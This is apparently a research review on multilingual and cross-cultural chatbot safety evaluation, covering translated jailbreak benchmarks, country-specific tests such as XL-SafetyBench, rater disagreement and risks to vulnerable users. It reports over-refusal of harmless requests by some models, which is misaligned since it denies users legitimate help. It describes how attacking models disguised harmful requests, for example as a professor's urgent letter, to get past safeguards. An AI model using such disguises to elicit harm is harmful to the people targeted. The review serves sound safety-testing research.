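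Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million responses.

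Most prompts were no harder in translation. For equally robust chatbots, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages.

Translation quality, as scored by four automatic measures, explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$ between prompts (a correlation of about −0.10). Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with $\tau$ (−0.01).

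Bad translations still mattered where they occurred. The average $\tau$ was 0.58 for translations that native speakers rated poor or unintelligible, and 0.13 for those they rated good or excellent. Only 40 of the 945 translations were that bad, too few to explain much of the overall variation, but six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme outliers. In Bengali, an English prompt about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm became a prompt about how to warm up a car, and 57% of the responses to it counted as unsafe. If those responses explained how to warm up a car, that rate is the result of a faulty test.

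The hot-wiring prompt also affects the study's conclusions about kinds of harm. It accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of $\tau$, each in a different language. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 that involve theft average 4.0. Without the seven from the hot-wiring prompt, the theft average drops to about 2.1. That is slightly below the average for discrimination (2.2), which they give as an example of a more abstract harm with smaller gaps. Weapons still fit the pattern, with an average of 2.7.

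According to the MultiJail paper, native speakers translated its prompts. Tests that rely on machine translation probably contain more errors. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, found errors in 71% of Bengali and 36% of Malay prompts that a language model had translated without further refinement. After automatic refinement and human review, the error rates fell to 12% and 3%. They also wanted the prompts to suit the local culture, so they may have counted more things as errors than Zhang's native speakers did. Still, these error rates are a reason for caution about results like Gaikwad's, which came from machine-translated prompts.

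A difference between languages can also persist when the translations are good. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how often ten models agreed to open a web page for a harmful request. They agreed 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. When the researchers kept only the requests that passed the strictest checks of meaning and harmful intent, the difference was still 23.3 points.

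Some prompts may come across differently in another culture even when the translation is perfect. In Zhang's study, native speakers examined 30 outliers whose translations they had given the top rating, and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. One prompt, for example, asks for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the speakers also thought the request seemed different in their culture, for instance less threatening or less specific. Because they examined only outliers, we can't tell whether such gaps are rarer among ordinary prompts. The other 18 outliers remain unexplained.

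Zhang and colleagues also left out one language at a time, fitted the item response model to the other nine, and predicted which responses in the missing language would be safe. The average AUROC was 0.875 with or without $\tau$, because nobody can estimate how a translation changes a prompt without data in that language. The predictions therefore depend on how robust the chatbot is and how hard the prompt is in the other languages, and both seem to carry over well.

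This result is about ranking, like the AUROCs of the hospital models. The predictions include no measured $\gamma$ for the new language, so a company can't use them to tell whether its rate of unsafe responses there will be 2% or 10%. The comparison with simpler methods was also weak, because none of them used a prompt's average result in the other nine languages, which might have predicted nearly as well as the item response model.

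### How far to trust the estimates

Choosing anchors is the weakest step, because the researchers had to find prompts that behave alike in every language before they had a scale for comparing languages. The usual methods found either no anchors or anchors that covered too narrow a range of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had changed in translation. The table shows how often the method chose a changed prompt as an anchor when half of all prompts had changed, so a random choice would be wrong about 50% of the time.

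| Direction of the changes | Anchors that were wrong |
|---|---|
| As many prompts became harder as easier | 4% |
| 59% of the changed prompts became harder, as in the real estimates | 27% |
| All the changed prompts became harder | 60% |

The method was worse than random when every change went in the same direction. That could easily happen in practice, for instance if translation into Swahili tends to make harmful requests harder to recognise. The 59% in the middle row comes from the method the simulation is testing, so that row is only a weak check. Bad anchors would shift difficulty between $\gamma$ and $\tau$, which matters for finding faulty prompts, but they would not change the raw rates of unsafe responses.

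Estimates for individual prompts also depend on the reference language. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages in place of English. On average, the lists of the 100 largest gaps for two reference languages had only about 55 entries in common. The ranking of chatbots by ability was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.88.

Another assumption is that each prompt has the same $\alpha$ in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give a reason to doubt this. They fitted item response models to translated tests of maths and general knowledge, using answers from just over 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Between pairs of languages, the correlation averaged about 0.5 for question difficulty but only about 0.1 for the parameter equivalent to $\alpha$.

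A change in $\alpha$ can look like a change in safety. If $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.5 in the worked example, the probability of a safe response would again drop from 0.95 to 0.82, even though the chatbot was just as robust and the prompt just as hard. An analysis with a single $\alpha$ per prompt would wrongly attribute this drop to one of the other terms.

Dhar and colleagues also found differential item functioning relative to English in 48.3% of the maths questions and 31.8% of the knowledge questions. The share was 69% for knowledge questions in Swahili. These tests measure ability rather than safety, but the results suggest that prompts that work the same way in ten languages are hard to find.

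GPT-5.2 was a fairly reliable judge. Its labels matched those of two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of 300 responses, whereas judge and human labels in the joint testing exercise differed on up to 18.9% of items in a language. However, the check covered only 30 responses per language, and the evaluators used Google Translate for languages other than English, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead raised the measured rate of unsafe responses for one version of GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%.

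Some of the outliers may be judging errors. Three LLM judges disagreed on 17.7% of the responses to the prompts with the 100 largest gaps, compared with 9.8% of the rest. Few studies compare judges in this way. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of language technology research, found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 of them used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge.

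### Whether English results are always too optimistic

In Zhang's study, 22 of the 61 chatbot configurations did worst in English, so English results are not always too optimistic. They were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, but the share was similar when the researchers counted each model once (6 of 16). Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models followed the more familiar pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

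Grok might have looked safer in other languages only because it didn't understand the prompts. To check this, the researchers had another model search Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or an answer on an unrelated topic. It found them in 2.2% of the responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and in 4% of those in Javanese alone. Excluding those responses raised the rate of unsafe responses in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. The check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would miss refusals by a chatbot that noticed one suspicious word but didn't understand the rest.

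Failure to understand is a much bigger problem in small models. Nawal and colleagues required four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in Chinese or Hindi, and had an LLM audit the responses that were not harmful. Of those responses, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer.

The English origin of the prompts could also explain why some chatbots do worst in English. A request that sounds natural in English may be stiff or vague in Korean, which may make a chatbot less likely to give a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues reply that this should affect all chatbots, yet only some do worst in English. They also repeated the test with another set of prompts, XSafety, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, out of 53. But XSafety is also translated from English, and eight OpenAI configurations had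 replaced eight Grok ones among the 22. Which chatbots do worst in English therefore seems to depend partly on the prompts.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found similar differences between open models. They took English requests from two existing collections, HarmBench and WildGuard, and produced versions in up to 60 languages. The table shows the share of requests that drew unsafe responses:

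| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The English result is too pessimistic for Llama and far too optimistic for Olmo, while for Gemma the direction of the error depends on the collection. The translated versions also change the harmful details, such as which drug a request mentions, so language may not be the only cause of these differences.

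Other studies disagree about particular models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that English was the safest of ten languages for open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) used MultiJail, as Zhang and colleagues did, but found the fewest harmful responses in English for every model, including a DeepSeek model that responded harmfully to 13.0% of the Swahili prompts. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek's configurations did worst in English, and they responded unsafely to only about 3% of prompts across all languages. The 2026 study found no statistically significant differences between languages within each model, so chance may explain part of the conflict.

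A company therefore can't adjust an English result for other languages by adding a fixed margin, because it doesn't know in advance whether the true rate in those languages is higher or lower.

A model that gives fewer unsafe responses may also refuse too many harmless requests. Ning and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a vulnerability score of 14.0 in English, 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai, where lower is safer, but in Arabic and Thai it was often too sensitive to harmless content. To detect this problem, Neuwinger and colleagues pair harmful requests with harmless ones that have the same wording apart from a few details. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe responses to only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench requests, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. The refusal figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they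 checked.

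## When countries differ in what is harmful

Comparing a chatbot's safety in English and Swahili is simple for responses that are equally harmful everywhere, such as instructions for making nerve gas. But laws, institutions and customs differ, so other responses can do harm in one country and none in another. In the formula for the harm rate, this is a difference in $h_p$, which reweighting can't correct.

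### Local harms, laws and norms

Some harms exist in only one country. Under a South Korean arrangement called *jeonse*, tenants pay the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent and get it back when they move out. A swindler can forge the property register to hide existing mortgages, then collect the deposit and keep it. Testers who translate American prompts into Korean won't find out whether a chatbot will help with this fraud, because American prompts don't mention *jeonse*.

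*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to collect local cases. The AI company Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as "global" (recognisable to people everywhere) or "local" (dependent on a particular culture or history). Training a model on the local prompts also made it handle the global ones better.

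In other cases the same act is legal in one country and illegal in another. Canada's safety institute encountered this problem when it checked the Cantonese responses in the joint testing exercise. The prompts were in Hong Kong's dialect, but the annotators applied the laws and customs that matter to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his copyright in Canada expired at the start of 2016, so reciting the poem to a Canadian breaks no law. In the United Kingdom, copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so Eliot's work is protected until the end of 2035. Vij and colleagues advise testers to take the region into account when they choose prompts. A prompt's language doesn't determine which laws apply, since Cantonese speakers live in Hong Kong, Macau, Malaysia,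 Singapore, Canada and other places with their own laws.

A grading rule can allow for such differences. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) includes questions such as whether it is legal to drink alcohol at 18 or to grow cannabis at home. An answer gets full marks only if it says the law differs between countries. The same rule can then be used in every country, but it rewards a chatbot for saying "it depends" to a user who wanted to know about one country.

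Harm is least clearly defined when it comes from breaking a social norm. Chrysanthemums signify death in France, so giving them as a gift can offend, and many people in Türkiye find it disrespectful to throw bread away. Neither act is illegal, and some people in each country don't mind.

### A test built country by country

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) has a separate test for each of ten countries, in one language per country: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (in Hindi), Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each test has 450 jailbreaks and 100 everyday requests that contain a cultural mistake, for a total of 5,500 test cases.

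The jailbreaks cover 50 topics per country. Half are the same everywhere, such as voice phishing, and half are local, such as *jeonse* fraud. A language model with web search proposed the local topics, another model checked them, and two native speakers ranked those that passed. Models then drafted harmful requests on every topic, and the native speakers chose three for each. Finally, an attacking model disguised each request until it worked, separately for each of three older chatbots. The *jeonse* request, for example, became an urgent letter from a professor who needs historical data on property fraud. The researchers kept one successful attack per request for each chatbot, so every country has 50 × 3 × 3 = 450 attacks.

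For the everyday requests, the researchers chose 20 sensitivities per country and wrote five scenarios for each. Each scenario includes a mistake as a minor detail in a larger task. For example, a user might ask for help with plans that involve throwing bread away, and the model passes if it notices the problem.

Both tests evaluated ten leading models from around the world. On average, 34.5% of the attacks succeeded on the American items, the lowest rate among the ten countries, and 57.0% on the Emirati items, the highest. The models detected 69.5% of the cultural mistakes in the American scenarios but only 37.7% in the Indian ones.

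Lack of knowledge explains only part of the low cultural scores. When the researchers asked directly about the same 200 sensitivities, the models recognised 83.2% of them, compared with 49.9% when the mistake was a detail in a longer task. Grok-4.20 dropped from 83.9% to 25.4%. Testing Grok only with direct questions would therefore have greatly overstated how often it recognised these mistakes in ordinary use.

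Local topics don't explain the high attack success rates abroad. Attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time on local topics and 44.2% on shared ones, a difference of about one point, while the United States and the Emirates differ by more than 22 points. The comparison understates the effect of local knowledge, because the shared topics also included local details such as the names of local banks. Still, once testers know that *jeonse* fraud exists, models seem to resist it about as well as any other crime.

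The effects of country and language are hard to separate, because each country has only one language in the test. Choi and colleagues also tested the models on the cultural scenarios for seven countries in English. The average was 47.5% both ways, and no country's result moved by more than 6.3 points. The language of the prompt therefore accounts for little of the 32-point gap between the United States and India in noticing cultural mistakes. That check doesn't cover the jailbreaks, and general ability in a language doesn't explain those results well. The models scored almost the same on a knowledge test in Turkish and Arabic (84.5% and 84.7%), but 39.1% of the Turkish attacks succeeded and 57.0% of the Arabic ones.

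Choi and colleagues also tested 27 local models, each developed by a company or institute for one of the nine countries other than the United States. Some of these models had low attack success rates because many of their responses were irrelevant or incoherent, not because they refused harmful requests. The table shows how the responses of four of them divide into harmful responses, irrelevant or incoherent responses, and refusals.

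| Model | Country | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 had a lower attack success rate than Sarvam, but this doesn't show that it is safer. Param2 refused only 3.1% of the attacks, and most of its other responses were harmless only because they were useless, whereas Sarvam usually refused. Among the seven local models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. Across all 27 models, the attack success rate and the rate of irrelevant or incoherent replies had a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a response can't be both harmful and irrelevant, so more of one leaves less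 room for the other.

### Whether a ranking holds in another country

These are the attack success rates of the ten leading models in three of the countries:

| Model | United States | Spain | Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 4.0% | 4.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% |
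| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.3% | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The exact rates clearly don't transfer. To see how far the ranking does, one can calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

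$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a model's ranks in the two countries, and $n$ is the number of models. Between the United States and the Emirates, the squared differences add up to 34, so the correlation is 1 − 204/990, or 0.79. It is 0.85 between the United States and Spain, and 0.94 between the United States and both France and Indonesia.

These correlations are high mainly because the models differ so much. In every country, Claude 4.5 Sonnet resists nearly every attack and Mistral resists almost none. When models are closer together, the American ranking is a poor guide to their ranking elsewhere. GPT-5.4 is the weakest of the four OpenAI and Google models on the American items and the strongest on the Emirati ones. It does 11 points worse than Gemini 3 Flash on the American items and 16 points better on the Emirati ones. With 450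 attacks per country, that reversal is too large to attribute to chance. Among these four models, the rank correlation between the two countries is −0.4.

Even when results from two countries are highly correlated, relying on one country's results in the other can lead to a serious mistake. A Spanish company that relied on the American results might choose Grok over Claude 4.6 Opus, because attacks on Grok succeeded slightly less often (3.1% of the time against 4.0%). On the Spanish items, attacks on Grok succeeded 48.2% of the time and attacks on Opus 4.2%.

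Whether a model passes can also depend on the country. If a company accepted only models with a success rate below 10%, four models would pass in the United States, two in Spain and one in the United Arab Emirates.

The models' ranking was more stable for cultural mistakes. The rank correlation between the United States and India was about 0.93, although every model scored at least 21 points lower on the Indian scenarios. A customer could therefore use the American results to choose the more culturally aware model for India, but not to predict its score there.

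A comparison based on court records found less agreement. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie et al., 2025) tested models on 5,747 requests for help with 269 types of crime, using scenarios from Chinese and American judgments. Across 12 model configurations, the rank correlation between the Chinese and American results was only about 0.49. Qwen-3, a small Chinese model, responded safely to 76.1% of the Chinese requests and 44.3% of the American ones with extended reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini did better on the American requests (71.4% against 60.4%), and GPT-4o scored 57.2% on both. Models may do best on the laws their developers had in mind, but these few cases are weak evidence for that, and Mistral's French model also did better on the American requests.

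All these comparisons mix the behaviour of the models with the difficulty of the prompts. Item response theory could separate the two for translated prompts, because every language had the same ones. Here each country has its own prompts, so a high rate in the Emirates may be partly due to better attacks. Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had fooled one of three older models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, which may have put newer models from those companies at a disadvantage. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of the jailbreak responses they checked, and its errors may differ by country. Developers have since released newer models, so the rates are out of date. Still, a reversal as large as Grok's shows that good results on American prompts do not guarantee good results on Spain's.

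### How much people disagree about safety

Choi and colleagues had two native speakers per country, each of whom had lived there for at least 15 years, rate how strongly a cultural mistake would offend people there. The pairs agreed only moderately, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A country therefore has no single $h_p$ for such cases, and someone has to combine the differing opinions.

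The measured harm rate depends on how people's judgments are combined. If 40% of a country's population finds each of a chatbot's responses harmful, the harm rate is 40% when the judgments are averaged, but zero when each response is labeled by majority vote.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first large collections of opinions on whether chatbot conversations are safe. For part of it, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The majority of these raters disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A company can therefore get very different results from one population depending on whether it asks specialists or the public.

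Groups within the country also disagreed. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Seventy percent of the Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. At these rates, most members of a panel of only Black and White raters would call it unsafe only if more than about 41% of the panel were Black. The two groups had only 23 and 25 members. The researchers also picked this example to illustrate disagreement, so most conversations probably divide people less.

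The best evidence on differences between countries comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 records for collections of safety ratings that reported both where the raters came from and facts such as age and gender, and found eight. They then fitted a model in which the rating that person $i$ gives to item $j$ is

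$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{C(i)} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The term $v_j$ is how unsafe the item seems to people in general, $u_i$ is how strict the person is, $\beta_{C(i)}$ is how strict the person's cultural zone is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. The zones are groups of countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs.

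Most of the variation in strictness was between people from the same part of the world. On average, the zone explained about 5% of the variation between people. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about as much, and the zone still explained 4.6% after the researchers accounted for them. The highest figure, 18%, comes from a collection in which raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between the images may have contributed. Without that collection, the average is about 3%.

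The 5% leaves out some disagreement, though, because the model gives each zone a single level of strictness. If people in one zone object more to insults against religion and people in another object more to insults against gay people, the two differences can cancel out.

Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for items that only one culture considers unsafe. They divided countries into four groups, according to whether their people are more traditional or more secular, and whether they put more weight on security or on self-expression. For each item and group $q$, they used the votes to estimate $H_q$, the probability that most people in the group would call the item unsafe. The probability that this group alone would object is then

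$$S_q = H_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - H_r)$$

and an item counts as culturally sensitive if $S_q$ is above 0.5 for one group. One of the items is a comment that calls the Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many decades it will take to wise up. None of eight raters from secular countries objected, and all five from traditional ones did. That gives $H$ = 0.002 for the secular group and 0.98 for the traditional one, so $S$ is about 0.98 if no other group rated the comment.

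In most of the collections, roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive. The part of DICES with raters from India and the United States has 990 conversations, including 107 (about 11%) that only the Indian raters objected to and 23 (about 2%) that only the American raters objected to. An all-American panel would therefore have passed the 107, and an all-Indian panel would have passed the 23.

Some of these items are labeled culturally sensitive by chance. Suppose two groups have identical views, and every rater has a one in three chance of calling an item unsafe. If three people from each group rate it, the minimum that Saakyan and colleagues required, the item will count as culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. If $S$ has to exceed 0.7, this happens only about 2% of the time. Most of the collections had many more raters per item, which makes chance labels rarer, but the stricter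 limit is still safer. In the actual data, it reduces the share of items counted as culturally sensitive from about 10% to about 3%.

The researchers also tested whether language models could stand in for the missing raters by having four fairly small models predict how each cultural group would vote. On the collection that covered all four groups, none consistently beat a rule that labels everything unsafe. A tester who has only American raters therefore can't yet replace Indian raters by telling a model of this kind to judge as an Indian would.

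Nationality is also a crude way to choose raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five people who judged pairs of prompts and AI-generated images for safety. Panels of South Asian, Latin American or Black raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 pairs that panels of other raters marked safe, although nearly all the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. In *Who and What?* (2026), Maurer, Linde and Lapesa analysed four collections of ratings of harmful language and found that raters' attitudes and the words in the text played a strong role, but the patterns varied considerably between collections. A company therefore can't assume that a group difference found in one set of ratings will be the same size in another.

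Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three specialists rated responses about mental health on a five-point scale. One gave scores that averaged 0.55 points higher than another's. When rating whether responses kept proper boundaries, the stricter of the two gave 92% of the responses a 2, including nearly all of those the more lenient one gave a 4. Each specialist was consistent, so they seem to have applied different standards rather than made random errors. If a company used one of them to rate responses in France and the other in Japan, their different standards would look like a difference between the countries.

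### Harms that nobody put on the list

Raters can only judge the responses that testers show them, and those responses depend on a list of harms written in advance. Gaikwad argues that no amount of searching within such a list will reveal the harms missing from it. The argument is a reply to studies in which automated attackers found more weaknesses than human testers, faster and at lower cost. Some people concluded from these studies that AI can replace human testers.

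The people who write a benchmark decide which harms, attacks and settings it covers, and their choices reflect the laws and institutions they know. The resulting test rarely finds a harm they didn't list. An automated attacker has the same limit because it rewords prompts and searches known categories, so searching harder won't reveal a missing category. For example, an attacker given a list of American property crimes could try a million prompts without producing one about *jeonse*, a Korean lease in which the tenant pays a large refundable deposit instead of monthly rent.

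Gaikwad cites pulse oximeters as one precedent. These devices clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and the calibration was sound for the people it included but did not show how the devices would perform on anyone else. Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as White patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. Researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but nobody had fixed it.

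The precedent supports a slightly different conclusion from Gaikwad's. Everyone already knew that missing low oxygen was a harm, but the tests lacked patients with dark skin. This is closer to testing a chatbot only in English than to leaving out a kind of fraud. Gaikwad's example from cryptography is a better match. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures, weaknesses that more work on the mathematics would not have found.

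XL-SafetyBench suggests that automation can do more than Gaikwad allows, because a language model proposed the benchmark's local topics, including *jeonse* fraud. But the researchers had the model search the web for harms particular to each country instead of limiting it to a fixed list, and native speakers then chose from what it found. Such a search is more likely to find a fraud that newspapers and courts have described than one that nobody has written about.

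Developers can learn about missing harms after release, when users report problems and the developer adds them to its tests and training. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent, and cites the drop in unsafe responses outside English since 2023 as a likely result. But someone has to report the incident in a language and through a channel that reaches the developer. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain too many harms from English-speaking countries and too few from remote or marginalised groups. If developers respond faster to the reports they get, English speakers will benefit sooner, but this won't help people whose reports never reach a developer.

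Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument. The first is that an attacker limited to an English-centred list finds local harms as often as local people do. The second is that missed harms are spread evenly across languages and countries. The third is that reporting systems pick up harms in other languages as quickly as those in English. Gaikwad's small experiment with translated HarmBench prompts is relevant only to the second. Because it used an existing list, it could show that a model handles known harms worse in Swahili, but not that the list is missing a Kenyan harm.

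Gaikwad also cites MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in other languages than in English. That figure compares long conversations in those languages with single questions in English, so part of the increase may come from the length of the conversations rather than the language.

The argument about reporting is stronger for some countries than others. South Korea has a large press, its own AI companies and a government safety institute, so news of a chatbot that helps with *jeonse* fraud would probably reach the developer. A similar fraud among speakers of Twi or Hausa might go on much longer before anyone who writes safety tests heard of it.

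## When the same answer reaches different people

The same answer can harm some people more than others, even when they live in the same country, speak the same language and ask the same question. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who wants to lose weight to eat a bit less, walk more and weigh themselves once or twice a week. This is sensible advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old girl recovering from anorexia.

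In the formula for the harm rate, this difference is part of $h_p$. If an answer $y$ does harm only when the user acts on it, then

$$h_p(x, y) = \sum_g P_p(g \mid x)\, a_g\, d_g$$

where $P_p(g \mid x)$ is the share of people asking question $x$ who belong to group $g$, $a_g$ is the chance that someone in this group acts on the answer, and $d_g$ is the chance that acting on it harms them. In a made-up example, 2% of the adults who ask about weight loss have had an eating disorder. Half of them follow the advice, a fifth of those relapse because of it, and nobody else comes to harm. The risk of the answer is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.2%. On a service for teenagers, where 10% of those who ask have had an eating disorder, it is 1%. An LLM judge that sees only the question and the answer can't tell the two services apart.

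### Rating advice with and without a user in mind

The girl is one of 72 invented users in *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much a safety rating depends on knowing who asked. The researchers chose eight themes in health and personal finance, such as diet, stress, debt and home buying. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into six questions on each theme, without personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions.

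To create user profiles, the researchers recruited Americans with a postgraduate degree who said they had worked in health care or financial advice. The recruits described imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, and the researchers kept the three best profiles per level and theme. A highly vulnerable client has several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. OpenAI's model o3 then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a client profile and then with one.

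| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") when rated without a user profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for highly vulnerable clients. The three chatbots rank in the same order in every column, although some of the differences are too small to mean much. A company could therefore have used the ratings without profiles to choose a chatbot for vulnerable users, but not to decide whether it was safe enough for them.

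Part of the drop comes from the judge's instructions. Only the prompt with a user profile included a rule that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the general scoring rules suggest, and that users with strong resources may score one point higher. If the judge always took off the full point, this rule would account for about half of the two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings, and they advise readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

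Their two worked examples differ in strength. The one about the girl is convincing, because people recovering from anorexia should avoid counting and weighing, and the chatbot mentioned eating disorders only in a note at the end. In the other, a delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot tells him first to put it in a savings account while he thinks, then to pay off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues object that savings earn about 4% while the card charges more than 20%. On $3,500, the difference is about $47 a month, so the advice is seriously harmful only if he never gets to the second step. They think he may not, because the answer is full of financial terms he doesn't know.

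Users can tell the chatbot about themselves, so in a second experiment the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts by asking professionals which ones matter most for safe advice and, separately, by asking 100 regular chatbot users per theme which ones they would mention. The two lists largely agreed. With five facts, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable clients fell from just under two points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from a little over two points to 1.3–1.4 in health.

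The gap did not close, but the way it was measured may have made that impossible. For clients with low vulnerability, Claude's health answers averaged 4.98 without a profile and 5.12 with one, yet the reported gap is 0.90, so it seems to count differences in either direction. Such a gap stays above zero as long as individual ratings vary, and the one-point rule applied however well the chatbot had adapted its answer. These two effects could account for most of the remaining gap in finance, but the gap in health is harder to explain this way. The health gap may also be larger in practice, since people who say they would mention an eating disorder might not do so when they actually ask.

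### What people do with a correct answer

A chatbot can identify the right answer and still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios as if they were the patient, then chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

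| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

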